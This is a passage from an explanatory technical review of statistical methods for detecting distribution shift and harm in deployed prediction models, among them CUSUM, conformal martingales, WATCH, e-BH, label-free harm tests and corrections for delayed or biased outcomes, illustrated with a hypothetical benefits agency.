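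For a fixed 30 days, the Bonferroni correction would lower the daily significance level to 5%/30, or 0.17%. But a monitor that runs indefinitely has no fixed number of days to divide by. The agency can either accept false alarms and control how often they occur, or limit the chance that one ever occurs.

### Control charts and CUSUM

Shewhart's control chart allows occasional false alarms. The standard version raises an alarm when a value lies more than three standard deviations from its usual average. If daily values are normally distributed, this happens by chance on 0.27% of days, or once in 370 days on average. The 370 days is the average run length, the expected time to an alarm when nothing has changed. Statisticians weigh it against the detection delay, the time between a real change and the alarm.

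Shewhart's rule uses only the latest value, which can make it very slow to detect small changes, as *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (Halme and Koivunen, 2026) notes. The agency's daily share of low-income applicants varies by chance with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. If leaflets raise the share from 50% to 62%, the chart has a 96% chance of raising an alarm on the first day. If the share rises only to 51.25%, the alarm takes about 155 days on average.

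The cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which E. S. Page introduced in 1954, adds up weak evidence instead. For each observation, it adds the logarithm of a ratio, the probability of that observation after the change divided by its probability before, and it never lets the sum fall below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + log(f₁(Xₙ) / f₀(Xₙ)))

To detect the effect of the leaflets, the agency keeps a running sum, adding log(0.62/0.50) = 0.215 for every low-income applicant and log(0.38/0.50) = −0.274 for every other applicant. While the share is 50%, the steps average −0.030 and the sum keeps returning to zero. At 62%, they average +0.029 and the sum climbs until it passes an alarm limit b. A CUSUM of the daily shares with the same run length as the control chart would detect the small rise to 51.25% in about 29 days instead of 155.

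A higher limit makes false alarms rarer but detection slower. The average run length is at least eᵇ, whereas the delay is roughly b divided by the average step after the change. The table applies this to two possible shifts, each with a CUSUM designed for it:

| Average run length | Limit b | Delay if the share rises to 62% | Delay if the share rises to 53% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year (104,000 applicants) | 11.6 | 400 applicants (1 day) | 6,400 applicants (3 weeks) |
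| 10 years (1,040,000 applicants) | 13.9 | 480 applicants | 7,700 applicants (4 weeks) |

Making false alarms ten times rarer lengthens the detection delay by only a fifth. The size of the shift matters much more, since a shift a quarter as large takes 16 times as long to detect. According to Halme and Koivunen, no procedure can do substantially better when run lengths are long, and CUSUM has the shortest possible worst-case delay for a given run length.

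That result assumes that the designer knows the distributions before and after the change. Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues (2017) point out in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* that the distribution after the change is usually unknown in practice. For example, if the low-income share falls to 38%, the agency's CUSUM will drift towards zero even faster than before, and the change will go unnoticed.

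### Betting against exchangeability

A conformal test martingale needs neither distribution. It tests exchangeability, the assumption behind the agency's 90% guarantee, by betting against it. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) proposes using it to decide when a model needs retraining.

The monitor gives each case a score that is high when the case looks strange, such as the score behind the agency's prediction sets. It then ranks the new score among all the scores so far and computes a conformal p-value:

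p = (number of higher scores + θ · number of equal scores) / n

n is the number of cases so far, including the new one, which counts as tied with itself. The random number θ, between 0 and 1, breaks ties. If 49 of 999 earlier households have higher scores than the thousandth and none has the same score, p lies between 0.049 and 0.050.

If the cases are exchangeable, the newest case is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, as in the proof of conformal coverage. The p-value is then uniform, meaning equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Successive p-values are also independent, because the newest case's rank does not depend on the order in which the earlier cases arrived.

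The monitor starts with a wealth of 1. After each case, it multiplies its wealth by

1 + e(p − 0.5)

It has to choose e, which is −1, 0 or 1, before it knows p. Choosing e = −1 is a bet on small p-values, and therefore on strange cases. Four households might produce this record:

| Household | p-value | Multiplier with e = −1 | Wealth afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 1.45 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.74 |
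| 3 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.57 |
| 4 | 0.10 | 1.40 | 2.19 |

If p is uniform, the multiplier averages exactly 1, so the bet is fair. The monitor's wealth is then a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its present value. Wealth is unlikely to grow large in a fair game, so large wealth is evidence that the cases are not exchangeable. Thirteen p-values of 0.05 in a row would multiply the monitor's wealth by 1.45¹³, or about 125, and take it past an alarm limit of 100.

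Ville's inequality, which Jean Ville published in 1939, limits how often this happens by luck:

P(wealth ever reaches c) ≤ 1/c

To see why, suppose the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches c. Because the game is fair, its expected wealth cannot exceed the 1 it started with. Every run that reaches the limit ends with at least c, so the expected wealth is at least c times the probability of reaching the limit. That probability is therefore at most 1/c. With a limit of 100, the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs and however often the agency's staff check it.

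A real change rarely produces thirteen such p-values in a row. Suppose that after a change, p-values near 0 are three times as common as p-values near 1, with a steady decline in between. Wealth then typically grows by about 4% per case and reaches 100 after about 110 cases.

Nobody knows in advance which way to bet, so Vovk and colleagues divide the initial wealth equally among the three values of e. Before each new case, they pool 1% of the wealth and redistribute it equally, so that some money always backs each bet. They tested this on models that learned to predict the quality ratings of white wines and then had to rate red ones. With a random forest, wealth rose to around 10⁷⁰.

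How fast the alarm came depended heavily on the score. The table shows the median number of red wines before wealth reached 100, in 1,000 simulations:

| Score | Median delay |
|---|---|
| Distance from the nearest training wine | 29 |
| Signed prediction error, neural network | 55 |
| Signed prediction error, random forest | 70 |
| Absolute prediction error, random forest | 222 |
| Absolute prediction error, support vector regression | 720 |

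In at least a quarter of the simulations with the slowest score, no alarm came within 1,000 red wines. The fastest score does not use the ratings, so it also raises alarms for shifts that the model handles well. Scores based on errors avoid many of those alarms, but they require the true outcomes, which the agency has to wait several weeks to get.

The order in which applications arrive can also cause false alarms. If pensioners tend to apply on Mondays, applications are not exchangeable even when the population is stable. Vovk and colleagues suggest adding new cases in randomly shuffled batches, and the agency could treat each week's applications as a batch.

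### Controlling the whole run or the time between alarms

A monitor that bets on small p-values typically loses about 4% of its wealth per case while nothing changes. After a day of 400 cases without a change, it has about a hundred-millionth of its initial wealth left. The change that took 110 cases to detect at the start now takes about 530, because the monitor must first recover its losses. Vovk and colleagues' divided bets lose wealth more slowly, but the median wealth in their simulations was still down to 10⁻¹⁷²⁰ after a million cases without a change.

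They therefore combine the martingale with CUSUM, by topping up the monitor's wealth to 1 before each bet if it has fallen below that. This is the same as resetting the sum of logarithms to zero. In a variant, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, the monitor receives one new unit before every case, whatever its wealth:

Rₙ = (Rₙ₋₁ + 1) · (1 + e(pₙ − 0.5))

While the monitored assumption holds, the bets are fair, so a monitor that has received n units after n cases has an expected wealth of n. If it raises an alarm when its wealth reaches c, a false alarm therefore takes at least c cases on average. This controls the average run length but no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

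Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026) explain in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* that no monitor can have both a finite average run length and a false alarm probability below 100% over an endless run. If the probability is below 100%, some runs with no real change never end in an alarm, so the average run length is infinite. The researchers recommend whole-run control where a false alarm would do unacceptable harm, and run-length control where an occasional one is tolerable. The agency might choose whole-run control for a monitor that automatically sends every application to caseworkers, and run-length control for one that only notifies an analyst.

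Single runs can also differ widely from the average run length. When Vovk and colleagues set a target of one million cases, the average in 100,000 simulations with no change to detect was 1.125 million, but a quarter of the false alarms came within 320,000 cases. They warn that this variability can be a problem if retraining needs planning in advance.

In one of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas's examples, the loss of wealth makes a plain martingale almost certain to take more than about 9% of a long quiet period to detect the change that follows it. After two quiet years, the agency would wait more than two months for an alarm. They also prove that the CUSUM and Shiryaev–Roberts versions can be needlessly slow, with a delay that grows with the square root of the run length instead of its logarithm.

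Part of their remedy is to start a new martingale at every case. For whole-run control, the starting stakes sum to at most 1, so martingales that start late have very small stakes. For run-length control, each starts with a full unit. In a simulation with whole-run control, restarting cut the detection delay by a factor of about 350 for the changes that came latest in the run. Their full method also learns the score from the data. When a change follows a long quiet period, the method's delay approaches the best possible, which CUSUM achieves only if the distributions before and after the change are known. The proof assumes independent cases, and if the change comes early, the method has few pre-change cases to compare against.

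### Adapting to mild shifts with WATCH

An ordinary conformal martingale tests whether anything has changed, so it also reacts to harmless shifts. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han et al., 2025) presents a monitor that adapts to mild covariate shift and raises an alarm only when adaptation fails. In its example, a model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from a patient's age. The monitor should not raise an alarm for an influx of young adults, because their risk is low and easy to predict. It should raise one if the patient population is much older than the training data covered, or if a new microbe appears that is especially dangerous to children.

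WATCH changes the p-value by giving each earlier case a weight:

p = Σ wᵢ · (1 if score i is higher, θ if it is equal, 0 if it is lower)

Each case's weight is proportional to how common its inputs are now divided by how common they were before, and the weights add up to 1. After the leaflets, a low-income household gets a weight proportional to 0.62/0.50 = 1.24, and any other household gets one proportional to 0.38/0.50 = 0.76. The weighted reference data then contain 62% low-income households, like the live data. If households with the same income are as likely to be in high need as before, the weighted p-values are uniform again and the monitor's bets no longer gain on average.

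With many inputs, nobody knows the right ratios, so WATCH trains a classifier to distinguish new cases from old ones and derives the weights from the classifier's output. To decide when to start weighting, WATCH runs another martingale on the inputs alone, using the distance from the nearest earlier case as the score. Weighting begins when that martingale passes a limit.

The two martingales together suggest a cause:

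| Martingale on inputs | Weighted martingale | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Quiet | Quiet | No shift detected |
| Alarm | Quiet | Mild covariate shift, to which the weights have adapted |
| Alarm | Alarm | Covariate shift too extreme for the weights |
| Quiet | Alarm | Concept shift |

In the simplified rent example, this works for the leaflets and the rise in rents but fails for the charity's referrals, which change both the mix of incomes and the level of need within each income group. Both martingales would raise an alarm, and the agency would wrongly diagnose an extreme covariate shift. Two alarms therefore can't rule out a change in how outcomes depend on inputs.

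Prinster and colleagues tested WATCH with a neural network on tabular data about medical spending, bicycle hire and superconductors. In the medical data, they introduced a harmless covariate shift after the 500th of 3,000 test cases. The prediction intervals still covered at least 90% of outcomes, but the ordinary martingale raised an alarm. WATCH raised no alarm and narrowed its intervals. In a smaller test with images, WATCH also stayed below its alarm threshold when some images were slightly or moderately too bright, and it raised an alarm when most were severely too bright.

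They then created concept shifts and compared WATCH with tests by Podkopaev and Ramdas that track prediction errors directly. The table gives the average number of cases between the change and the alarm, over 200 runs:

| Dataset | WATCH, 1% false alarms over the whole run | Ordinary martingale, same control | Error tracking, same control | WATCH, run length 20,000 | Error tracking, run length 20,000 |
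|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 115 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bicycle hire | 190 | 192 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 170 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

Under whole-run control, both martingales were more than three times as fast as error tracking. Under run-length control, WATCH had a clear lead on only one of the three datasets, although it needed less than a second of computing time, compared with 82 to 216 seconds. The weighting barely affected the delay, so its benefit is avoiding unnecessary alarms. An alarm from error tracking shows that errors have increased, whereas a martingale can also raise an alarm because prediction sets have become too cautious.

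Whether WATCH adapts to a shift or raises an alarm can depend on the classifier it uses to compute weights. In an artificial example where a straight line could not separate old cases from new ones, logistic regression produced poor weights and WATCH raised an alarm. With a neural network, WATCH adapted to the same shift without raising an alarm.

### The assumption missing from the theory

The first four versions of the WATCH paper contained an incorrect theorem that weighted p-values are independent for any distribution of the data if the weights are correct. The fifth version adds a condition, which Prinster and colleagues call bag sufficiency, that a new case may depend on which cases came before but not on their order. They found the error after using an AI model, Claude Opus 5, to review the theory, and checked the corrections themselves.

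Their counterexample has three observations, each 0 or 1. The first two are fair coin tosses. If they are equal, the third is also a fair toss. Otherwise, the third always equals the second. Each p-value on its own is still uniform, but the second contains information about the third. When the second is below 0.5, a bet on a small third p-value gains 8.3% on average, even though the weights are exactly right. The game is no longer fair, so Ville's inequality does not apply.

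The correction does not affect the paper's experiments, because they test a hypothesis under which cases are independent, and independent cases satisfy bag sufficiency. The agency's applicants might not satisfy it, for example if people who receive help tell their neighbours, who then apply the next day. Each applicant would then resemble the most recent ones, and the order would matter.

The new version also discloses that the software departs from the theorem. To save computing time, WATCH stops adding cases to its reference data once it begins to adapt, so all later p-values share the same reference cases and may not be independent. Prinster and colleagues can restore the guarantee by drawing fresh reference data for every case, which few agencies have the resources to do, or by assuming that the reference scores match the true distribution exactly. But with 1,000 reference cases, chance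 alone typically moves the true coverage about one percentage point away from 90%. A monitor that runs long enough can detect that difference and raise a false alarm.

### Diagnosing faults in robots

Engineers also use several martingales to decide what to repair. In *Diagnostic Runtime Monitoring with Martingales*, Hindy, Luo and colleagues (2024) studied a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to steer along a runway. One martingale monitored the camera images and another monitored the model's estimates of the aircraft's distance from the centreline. A failing camera should mainly change the images, whereas a new airport should also change the estimates because its runway has a different width.

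Their martingale uses guesses instead of p-values. A neural network tries to distinguish recent data from older data, which it can do only half the time if nothing has changed. A correct guess multiplies wealth by 1.46 and a wrong one by 0.54, so thirteen correct guesses in a row are enough to pass a limit of 100. The network detected a degraded camera after 15 rounds on average and a new airport after 22, compared with 38 and 63 for a conformal martingale. Neither method raised a false alarm in 100 trials.

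The diagnosis matters because each fault needs a different remedy. The table shows the model's mean squared error, which was 0.17 before either fault:

| Fault | No action | Retraining on all data equally | Remedy for the other fault | Correct remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degraded camera | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.43 | 0.18 (new camera) |
| New airport | 0.77 | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.23 (retraining that favours recent data) |

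Hindy and colleagues also compared their monitors with scheduled maintenance, which applied every remedy at fixed intervals. Over 1,000 rounds, the monitored aircraft never crashed, while the one on scheduled maintenance crashed between 3.5 and 5.6 times on average. Maintenance at twice the fault rate produced a lower average error than monitoring, but the aircraft still crashed 3.8 times on average because errors could grow quickly between services.

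The same fault can set off more than one monitor. A degraded camera eventually set off the martingale on the estimates too, after 26 rounds, so the diagnosis depends on which alarm comes first. When the team added a brightness monitor, it reacted first to a change in brightness in 89% of trials. This kind of diagnosis works only for faults that the designers anticipated. Neither of the original monitors uses true outcomes, so the same pair at the agency would also miss the rise in rents, which changes neither the incomes nor the model's predictions.

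### Hundreds of monitors at once

The agency may want to monitor every input separately, in each district and for each group of applicants. If it runs 100 independent martingales, each with a limit of 100, the chance that at least one ever raises a false alarm can be as high as 63%. Raising every limit to 2,000 would reduce this to at most 5%, because each martingale would then have at most a 1 in 2,000 chance of ever raising a false alarm.

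A less strict approach controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, do this with e-values. An e-value is a non-negative number whose expected value is at most 1 if nothing has changed. The wealth of a test martingale is one example. They build on e-BH, a procedure that Wang and Ramdas published in 2022. It sorts the K e-values from highest to lowest and finds the largest number r for which the r-th value is at least

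K / (α · r)

It then raises an alarm for the top r monitors, and the false discovery rate is at most α. With 100 monitors and α = 5%, a single alarm needs an e-value of 2,000, but ten simultaneous alarms need only 200 each. Changes that affect many inputs at once are therefore easier to detect. The monitors need not be independent, which matters because incomes and employment change together. But each bet must be fair given the past data from all the monitors. A bet on employment that is fair given past employment may not be fair given past incomes as well.

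This guarantee does not hold for monitors that control the average run length. Even if nothing ever changes, such a monitor will eventually raise an alarm, and an analyst who first checks the dashboard then will see only false alarms. Dandapanthula and Ramdas conclude that any procedure with a finite average run length has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%.

As a compromise, they divide the error rate by the expected monitoring time and call the result "error over patience". If the agency wants a false discovery rate of at most 5% whenever it stops within 400 days, it can set α to 0.05/400. With 100 monitors, the limit is then 800,000/r. In their simulations with this setting, the method reported more true changes, and sooner, than a CUSUM procedure with a comparable guarantee.

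It takes more evidence to identify which inputs have changed than to detect that something has changed. To detect any change, the agency can pool the evidence from all its monitors. Halme and Koivunen compared six methods of doing this on 100 simulated data streams. Some were fastest when only one stream changed, while a method that pools many small disturbances became increasingly competitive as more streams changed. A combined alarm would be better suited to detecting a faulty nightly load, which can disturb many inputs at once, than a factory closure that affects one small group.

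For clinical AI, Dolin and colleagues recommend e-BH together with SAFFRON, a method for tests that arrive one after another. SAFFRON gives each test a share of a limited error budget and replenishes the budget after each discovery, so nobody has to fix the number of tests in advance. With e-BH, every additional monitor raises the alarm threshold for the others. Going from 100 to 1,000 monitors raises the e-value needed for a single alarm from 2,000 to 20,000. Because the e-value grows exponentially after a change, this lengthens the detection delay by about 30%, even if nobody looks at the 900 new monitors.

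## How is harm detected when true outcomes are late, missing or changed by the decisions?

Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, argue that a monitor should raise an alarm only when a chosen measure of error has risen by more than a stated tolerance. Many changes in the population do no harm, and needless alarms cause delays and expensive retraining.

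They also found that a monitor that detects change can miss harm. In a simulation, the share of one class rose from 25% to 75%, which lowered the model's accuracy by more than ten points. When the shift was present from the start, conformal test martingales did not detect it, because every new case resembled the earlier ones. When the first 100 cases came from the old distribution, only a small fraction of the martingales raised an alarm. A slow harmful drift and a slow harmless one also produced similar curves. These conditions were difficult because the martingales had to learn what was normal from the live cases. In the WATCH experiments, they started with reference cases and did much better.

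### A test for harm

The test compares two bounds. From held-out reference cases, the agency computes an upper bound U on the model's normal error. From live cases with known outcomes, it computes a lower bound Lₜ on the live error, and updates it as outcomes arrive. With a tolerance ε, the monitor raises an alarm when

Lₜ > U + ε

If both bounds are correct and the live error is within the tolerance, Lₜ cannot exceed U + ε, so a false alarm can occur only if at least one bound is wrong. If each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of ever being wrong, the chance of a false alarm over the whole run is at most 5%. This guarantee holds for any distribution shift, provided the cases are independent and the loss has a maximum. The agency can choose a loss that counts a wrongful refusal more heavily than a wrongful approval.

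Suppose a new version of the agency's model picks the wrong need band in 9% of 2,000 held-out cases. Hoeffding's inequality adds a margin of 3 points, so U is 0.12. With a tolerance of 0.05, an alarm needs a lower bound above 0.17. The table shows the bound after 500 live outcomes, for a single check and for the fifth of a series of checks:

| Observed live error | Lower bound, single check | Alarm? | Lower bound, fifth check | Alarm? |
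|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.189 | Yes | 0.164 | No |
| 0.22 | 0.159 | No | 0.134 | No |

A bound designed for a single check is too narrow when checks are repeated. The last two columns assume that the agency checks after every 100 outcomes and divides the 2.5% among all future checks, giving the i-th check a share of 6/(π²i²). If the observed error stays at 0.25, the alarm comes after 700 outcomes. Podkopaev and Ramdas use tighter bounds that adapt to the variation in the losses and remain valid at every moment.

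One experiment tested a model for handwritten digits with a tolerance of 10 percentage points, using batches of 50 images. Of several kinds of distortion, only moving the digit within the image was consistently harmful, although it looks the least harmful to a person. Another experiment monitored prediction sets for images of everyday objects, designed for 90% coverage, with a tolerance of 5 points. Of three levels of added fog, only the densest consistently triggered the alarm. A monitor of the images themselves might have flagged all these changes.

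The test can be slow to detect harm that begins late in a long run. If the population may keep changing, Lₜ bounds the average error since deployment, so early low error offsets later high error. Suppose the agency's model has an error of 9% for a year and 25% after that. The average reaches 17% only at the end of the second year.

Podkopaev and Ramdas's remedy is to start a new test at every time step and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. If each test has a false alarm probability of at most δ, the average time to a false alarm is at least 1/δ steps. With weekly steps, δ = 5% guarantees an average of only 20 weeks. Lowering δ to 0.5% guarantees almost four years but makes each test slower to raise an alarm.

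### When outcomes arrive late

If the agency learns a household's true need band only 90 days after the decision, it makes about 25,700 decisions before it sees the first outcome. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes this as a blind period, in which overseers must rely on indirect evidence of unknown quality. Once outcomes arrive at 2,000 a week, the agency collects 500 in less than two days, so a better statistical method would barely shorten the wait. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test remains valid when outcomes are late, but each alarm concerns decisions made three months earlier. After a repair, the agency must also wait three months for evidence that it worked.

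*Causal Parametric Drift Simulation* (2026) simulated a model whose performance got worse while its most important inputs kept the same distributions. When outcomes were available immediately, a monitor of the model's precision (the share of its positive predictions that are correct) raised an alarm soon after the decline began. When outcomes were delayed by months to years, which is realistic for mental health outcomes, the monitor raised no alarm before the simulation ended.

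When true outcomes arrive late, a monitor can check predictions against a substitute that is available sooner. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) describes work by Coombs and colleagues on software that reads medical images. A language model extracts diagnoses from radiologists' reports, the monitor compares them with the software's predictions, and hospital staff inspect the disagreements. The substitute labels can be wrong, so the hospital has to monitor the language model as well as the imaging software. If radiologists see the software's prediction before they write their reports, they may also repeat its errors, and the comparison would miss those mistakes.

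Another remedy is to estimate performance from the model's confidence. If a calibrated model gives its chosen answers an average probability of 90%, about 90% of them should be right. The open-source tool NannyML uses this idea in its confidence-based performance estimation.

The simplified rent example shows when such an estimate works. Its prediction sets always cover low-income households and, according to the model's probabilities, cover 80% of the others. The estimated coverage therefore depends only on the share of low-income applicants:

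| | Estimated coverage | Actual coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Reference data | 90% | 90% |
| Covariate shift (leaflets) | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| Label shift (referrals) | 92.4% | 86% |
| Concept shift (rents rise) | 90% | 82.5% |

The estimate is correct after the leaflets because the model's probabilities are still correct. In the last two rows those probabilities are out of date, and the estimate is too high. According to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, confidence-based estimates typically err in this direction when the relation between input and outcome changes.

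### Why inputs alone cannot reveal every concept shift

A cleverer calculation would not have found the effect of the rising rents. A monitor without outcomes bases its alarm on the inputs and on predictions computed from them, and the rise in rents changes the distribution of neither. Hence

P(alarm | rents rise) = P(alarm | no change)

If the monitor has a 5% false alarm rate, it has only a 5% chance of detecting the rise in rents. The agency can raise that chance only by letting the false alarm rate rise by the same amount. *MLDEMON* (Ginart, Zhang and Zou, 2022) makes the same point about any change that affects only the relation between input and outcome.

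A label-free method can still detect some harmful shifts, but it has to assume that the harm comes with a detectable change in the inputs. For example, suppose a model has always done badly with self-employed applicants. If their number doubles, the agency can expect more errors without seeing any outcomes. That inference fails if these applicants have meanwhile become easier to assess.

### Testing for harm without labels

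Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, turn this inference into a test. They train a second model on cases with known outcomes to predict the size of the first model's errors. Its predictions can be rough, as long as they tend to be higher for cases with large errors than for cases with small ones. They then use further labelled cases to set two thresholds, one above which an actual error counts as large and one above which a predicted error leads the monitor to flag the case. They choose the pair that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags below 20% of all flags.

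In live use, the monitor relies on the relation

share of large errors ≥ share flagged − share flagged wrongly

The agency can count flags immediately, but it does not know how many are wrong. Amoukou and colleagues assume that wrong flags are no more common among live cases than in the reference data. Suppose the monitor flagged 10% of reference cases, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly, and now flags 18% of live cases. Under the assumption, at most 2% of live cases are flagged wrongly, so at least 16% have large errors, twice the 8% correctly flagged in the reference data. But if the new applicants only look difficult, all the additional flags could be wrong.

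The assumption held in about half of the experimental checks. In the other half, the share of wrong flags usually exceeded the reference level by less than one percentage point. When the assumption fails, the false alarm guarantee is not exact, but small violations have little effect.

The researchers compared this method with a simpler one that tracks the average predicted error, using both artificial and natural shifts. They created the artificial shifts by bringing back groups of cases that were mostly or entirely missing from the training data. For the natural shifts, they trained a model for each US state on 2014 census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then applied it to other states and years.

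| | Harmful shifts detected | Share of alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial shifts, flagged cases | 83% | 11% |
| Artificial shifts, average predicted error | 67% | 41% |
| Census data, flagged cases | 48% | 1.9% |
| Census data, average predicted error | 1% | 19% |

The artificial shifts mainly changed who was in the data, which suits the method. In those tests, a shift counted as harmful only if the same method raised an alarm when given the true errors, so the two methods faced different standards. The census results are the better guide for the agency. There, few alarms were false, but the monitor missed about half of the harmful shifts, so the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that no harmful shift has occurred.

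Other label-free methods look for disagreement between models. Detectron, published by Ginsberg and colleagues in 2022, trains a second model to agree with the deployed one on old data but disagree with it as often as possible on new data. Frequent disagreement suggests that the old data do not determine the right answers for the new cases. But the second model can also disagree with a deployed model that is still correct. In tests by Amoukou and colleagues with 3,000 live cases, Detectron detected 98% of harmful shifts, but 60% of its alarms were false. Their own method detected 63%, and 2% of its alarms were false.

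*Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) presents D3M, a method that avoids training a new rival for every batch. D3M draws many slightly different versions of the model's last layer and records the highest share of cases on which any version disagrees with the model. It does this for many batches of ordinary data, then raises an alarm if the figure for a live batch is higher than, for example, 95% of the ordinary ones. The monitor does not need the training data after deployment, which helps when the data contain confidential records. Nguyen and colleagues report few false alarms on harmless shifts in tests that included hospital records. Their proofs that D3M detects harmful shifts and ignores harmless ones depend on assumptions about the shift and about how true labels relate to inputs. Rising rents would not change the disagreement,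 so D3M would miss them too.

### Buying a few labels

A caseworker can assess a household's need today instead of in 90 days, but this takes time away from other work, so the agency has to decide how many early assessments to make and when.

One policy is to buy labels on a fixed schedule. Another, called request-and-reverify, buys them only when a monitor of the inputs signals a change, so it buys none when a change, such as a rise in rents, doesn't show up in the inputs. MLDemon, a method by Ginart and colleagues, combines the two. It buys labels more often when the current anomaly score ranks unusually high among all earlier scores, but it never stops buying them, because the input monitor may miss a change. The budget sets the maximum rate, and the error that the agency can tolerate in its estimate of accuracy sets the minimum.

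How many labels the agency needs depends on how fast the world changes. Suppose the distribution changes by at most Δ per case, so that accuracy also changes by at most Δ. To know the accuracy to within ε, the agency needs roughly 1/ε² labels, and they go out of date after about ε/Δ cases. The share of cases to label is therefore about

(1/ε²) / (ε/Δ) = Δ/ε³

Suppose a system decides 2,000 cases a week and its accuracy can change by at most 5 percentage points in 20,000 cases. Ignoring constant factors, estimating accuracy to within 5 points takes 400 labels per 20,000 cases, or 40 a week. Halving the margin to 2.5 points takes eight times as many labels, or 320 a week. Ginart and colleagues prove that no policy can do substantially better in the worst case, and that request-and-reverify has no useful worst-case guarantee.

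The experiments compared the three policies on eight data streams, including spam emails, Australian weather and photographs of faces in which masks became more common. MLDemon had the best trade-off between labels and monitoring error in 19 of 24 comparisons. When labels were scarce, its accuracy estimates had errors about 20% smaller than those of request-and-reverify for the same number of labels. Request-and-reverify was sometimes slightly better, when the anomaly scores were very informative.

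Ginart and colleagues assume that experts answer at once and are always right. That is roughly true of a moderator judging whether an email is spam, but less true of a caseworker. No expert can say today whether a borrower will repay a loan next year.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, make each purchased label go further. A second model, such as a language model, guesses the outcomes of all the cases without labels. The monitor then uses the real labels to correct its bias:

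estimated error = error on unlabelled cases, by guesses + (error on labelled cases, by true outcomes − error on labelled cases, by guesses)

Suppose the agency's model is wrong in 12% of 2,000 cases according to the guesses. On 100 assessed cases, it is wrong in 20% according to the caseworkers and 13% according to the guesses. Adding that 7-point difference to the 12% gives an estimate of 19%. If the guesses and the caseworkers disagree in only nine of the 100 cases about whether the model was wrong, the estimate has a standard error of about 3 points, compared with 4 points from the 100 assessments alone. The guesses then improve precision about as much as 75 additional assessments would.

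Zhang and colleagues use this estimate in Podkopaev and Ramdas's test and prove that the false alarm guarantee holds however bad the guesses are. Bad guesses only make the estimate noisier, and the method learns over time how much to rely on them. In experiments with images, language models and a telecommunications system, the method monitored error more accurately and raised alarms sooner than existing methods.

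This is a stronger guarantee than any method without labels can give. It would hold even with only ten assessments a week, although detection would be slow. But the assessed cases must be a random sample of the live ones, and new assessments must arrive in every period.

### When refused applicants reveal nothing

The available outcomes are often far from a random sample. For example, a bank learns whether a borrower repays only if it grants the loan. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) explains that an error rate computed from such outcomes is invalid because the model's own decisions determine which cases are counted. Medical statisticians have long called this problem verification bias. It can occur, for example, when the result of a diagnostic test influences which patients get the biopsy that would show whether the test was right.

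Suppose the agency approves 1,200 of a week's 2,000 applications and caseworkers later assess only the approved households. The model is wrong about 5% of the approved households and 20% of the refused ones. The agency sees 60 errors among 1,200 outcomes and reports an error rate of 5%. The true rate across all applications is (60 + 160)/2,000, or 11%. Waiting for more outcomes from approved households would not correct the estimate.

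The remedy is to assess a random sample of the refused households and weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection:

estimated error = (1/N) · Σ (errorᵢ / πᵢ), over the assessed cases

Here N is the total number of decisions, errorᵢ is 1 if the model was wrong about case i and 0 otherwise, and πᵢ is the probability that the agency would assess the case. If the agency assesses one in ten refused households, it will find about 16 errors among the 80 it assesses. Each of these errors counts ten times, so the estimate is (60 + 16 · 10)/2,000, or 11%.

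The estimate is noisier than one based on complete outcomes. With 80 audits, the error rate among refused households has a standard error of 4.5 percentage points. The bounds in a sequential test are also wider, because a single audited error can count as ten errors.

Inverse weighting requires that every case has some chance of selection and that the agency knows this chance, which it does when it draws the sample itself. If it relied on households that appeal a refusal, it would have to guess how likely each was to appeal, and wrongly refused households may well appeal more often.

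The agency can audit a refusal without paying any assistance, and the audit may correct a mistake. A bank, however, must lend to an applicant it would otherwise reject to find out whether they would repay. If it never lends to applicants below a certain score, no weighting can recover their outcomes.

### When a prediction prevents the event

Some outcomes are recorded for everyone but no longer show whether the prediction was right. A model that predicts unplanned returns to hospital may lead clinicians to schedule a follow-up appointment that prevents the return. Researchers call this effect of predictions on outcomes performativity.

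Suppose 100 patients each have a predicted risk of 40%. Clinicians arrange follow-up for 90 of them, which halves the risk. The table compares an accurate model with one that has become too optimistic, because the true risk without follow-up has risen to 60%:

| | Expected from the predictions | Accurate model | Outdated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Returns among all 100 patients | 40 | 22 | 33 |
| Returns among the 10 without follow-up | 4 | 4 | 6 |

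Among all patients, the accurate model seems to overestimate the risk. The outdated model also seems to overestimate it, but by less, even though it now underestimates the risk. Outcomes among patients without follow-up reflect the true risk, but there are only ten such patients, so a monitor needs a long time to distinguish six returns from four. Their number falls as clinicians trust the model more.

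Conversely, a prediction can cause the outcome it predicts. For example, a hospital may be more likely to readmit an emergency patient because the model has labelled that patient high-risk.

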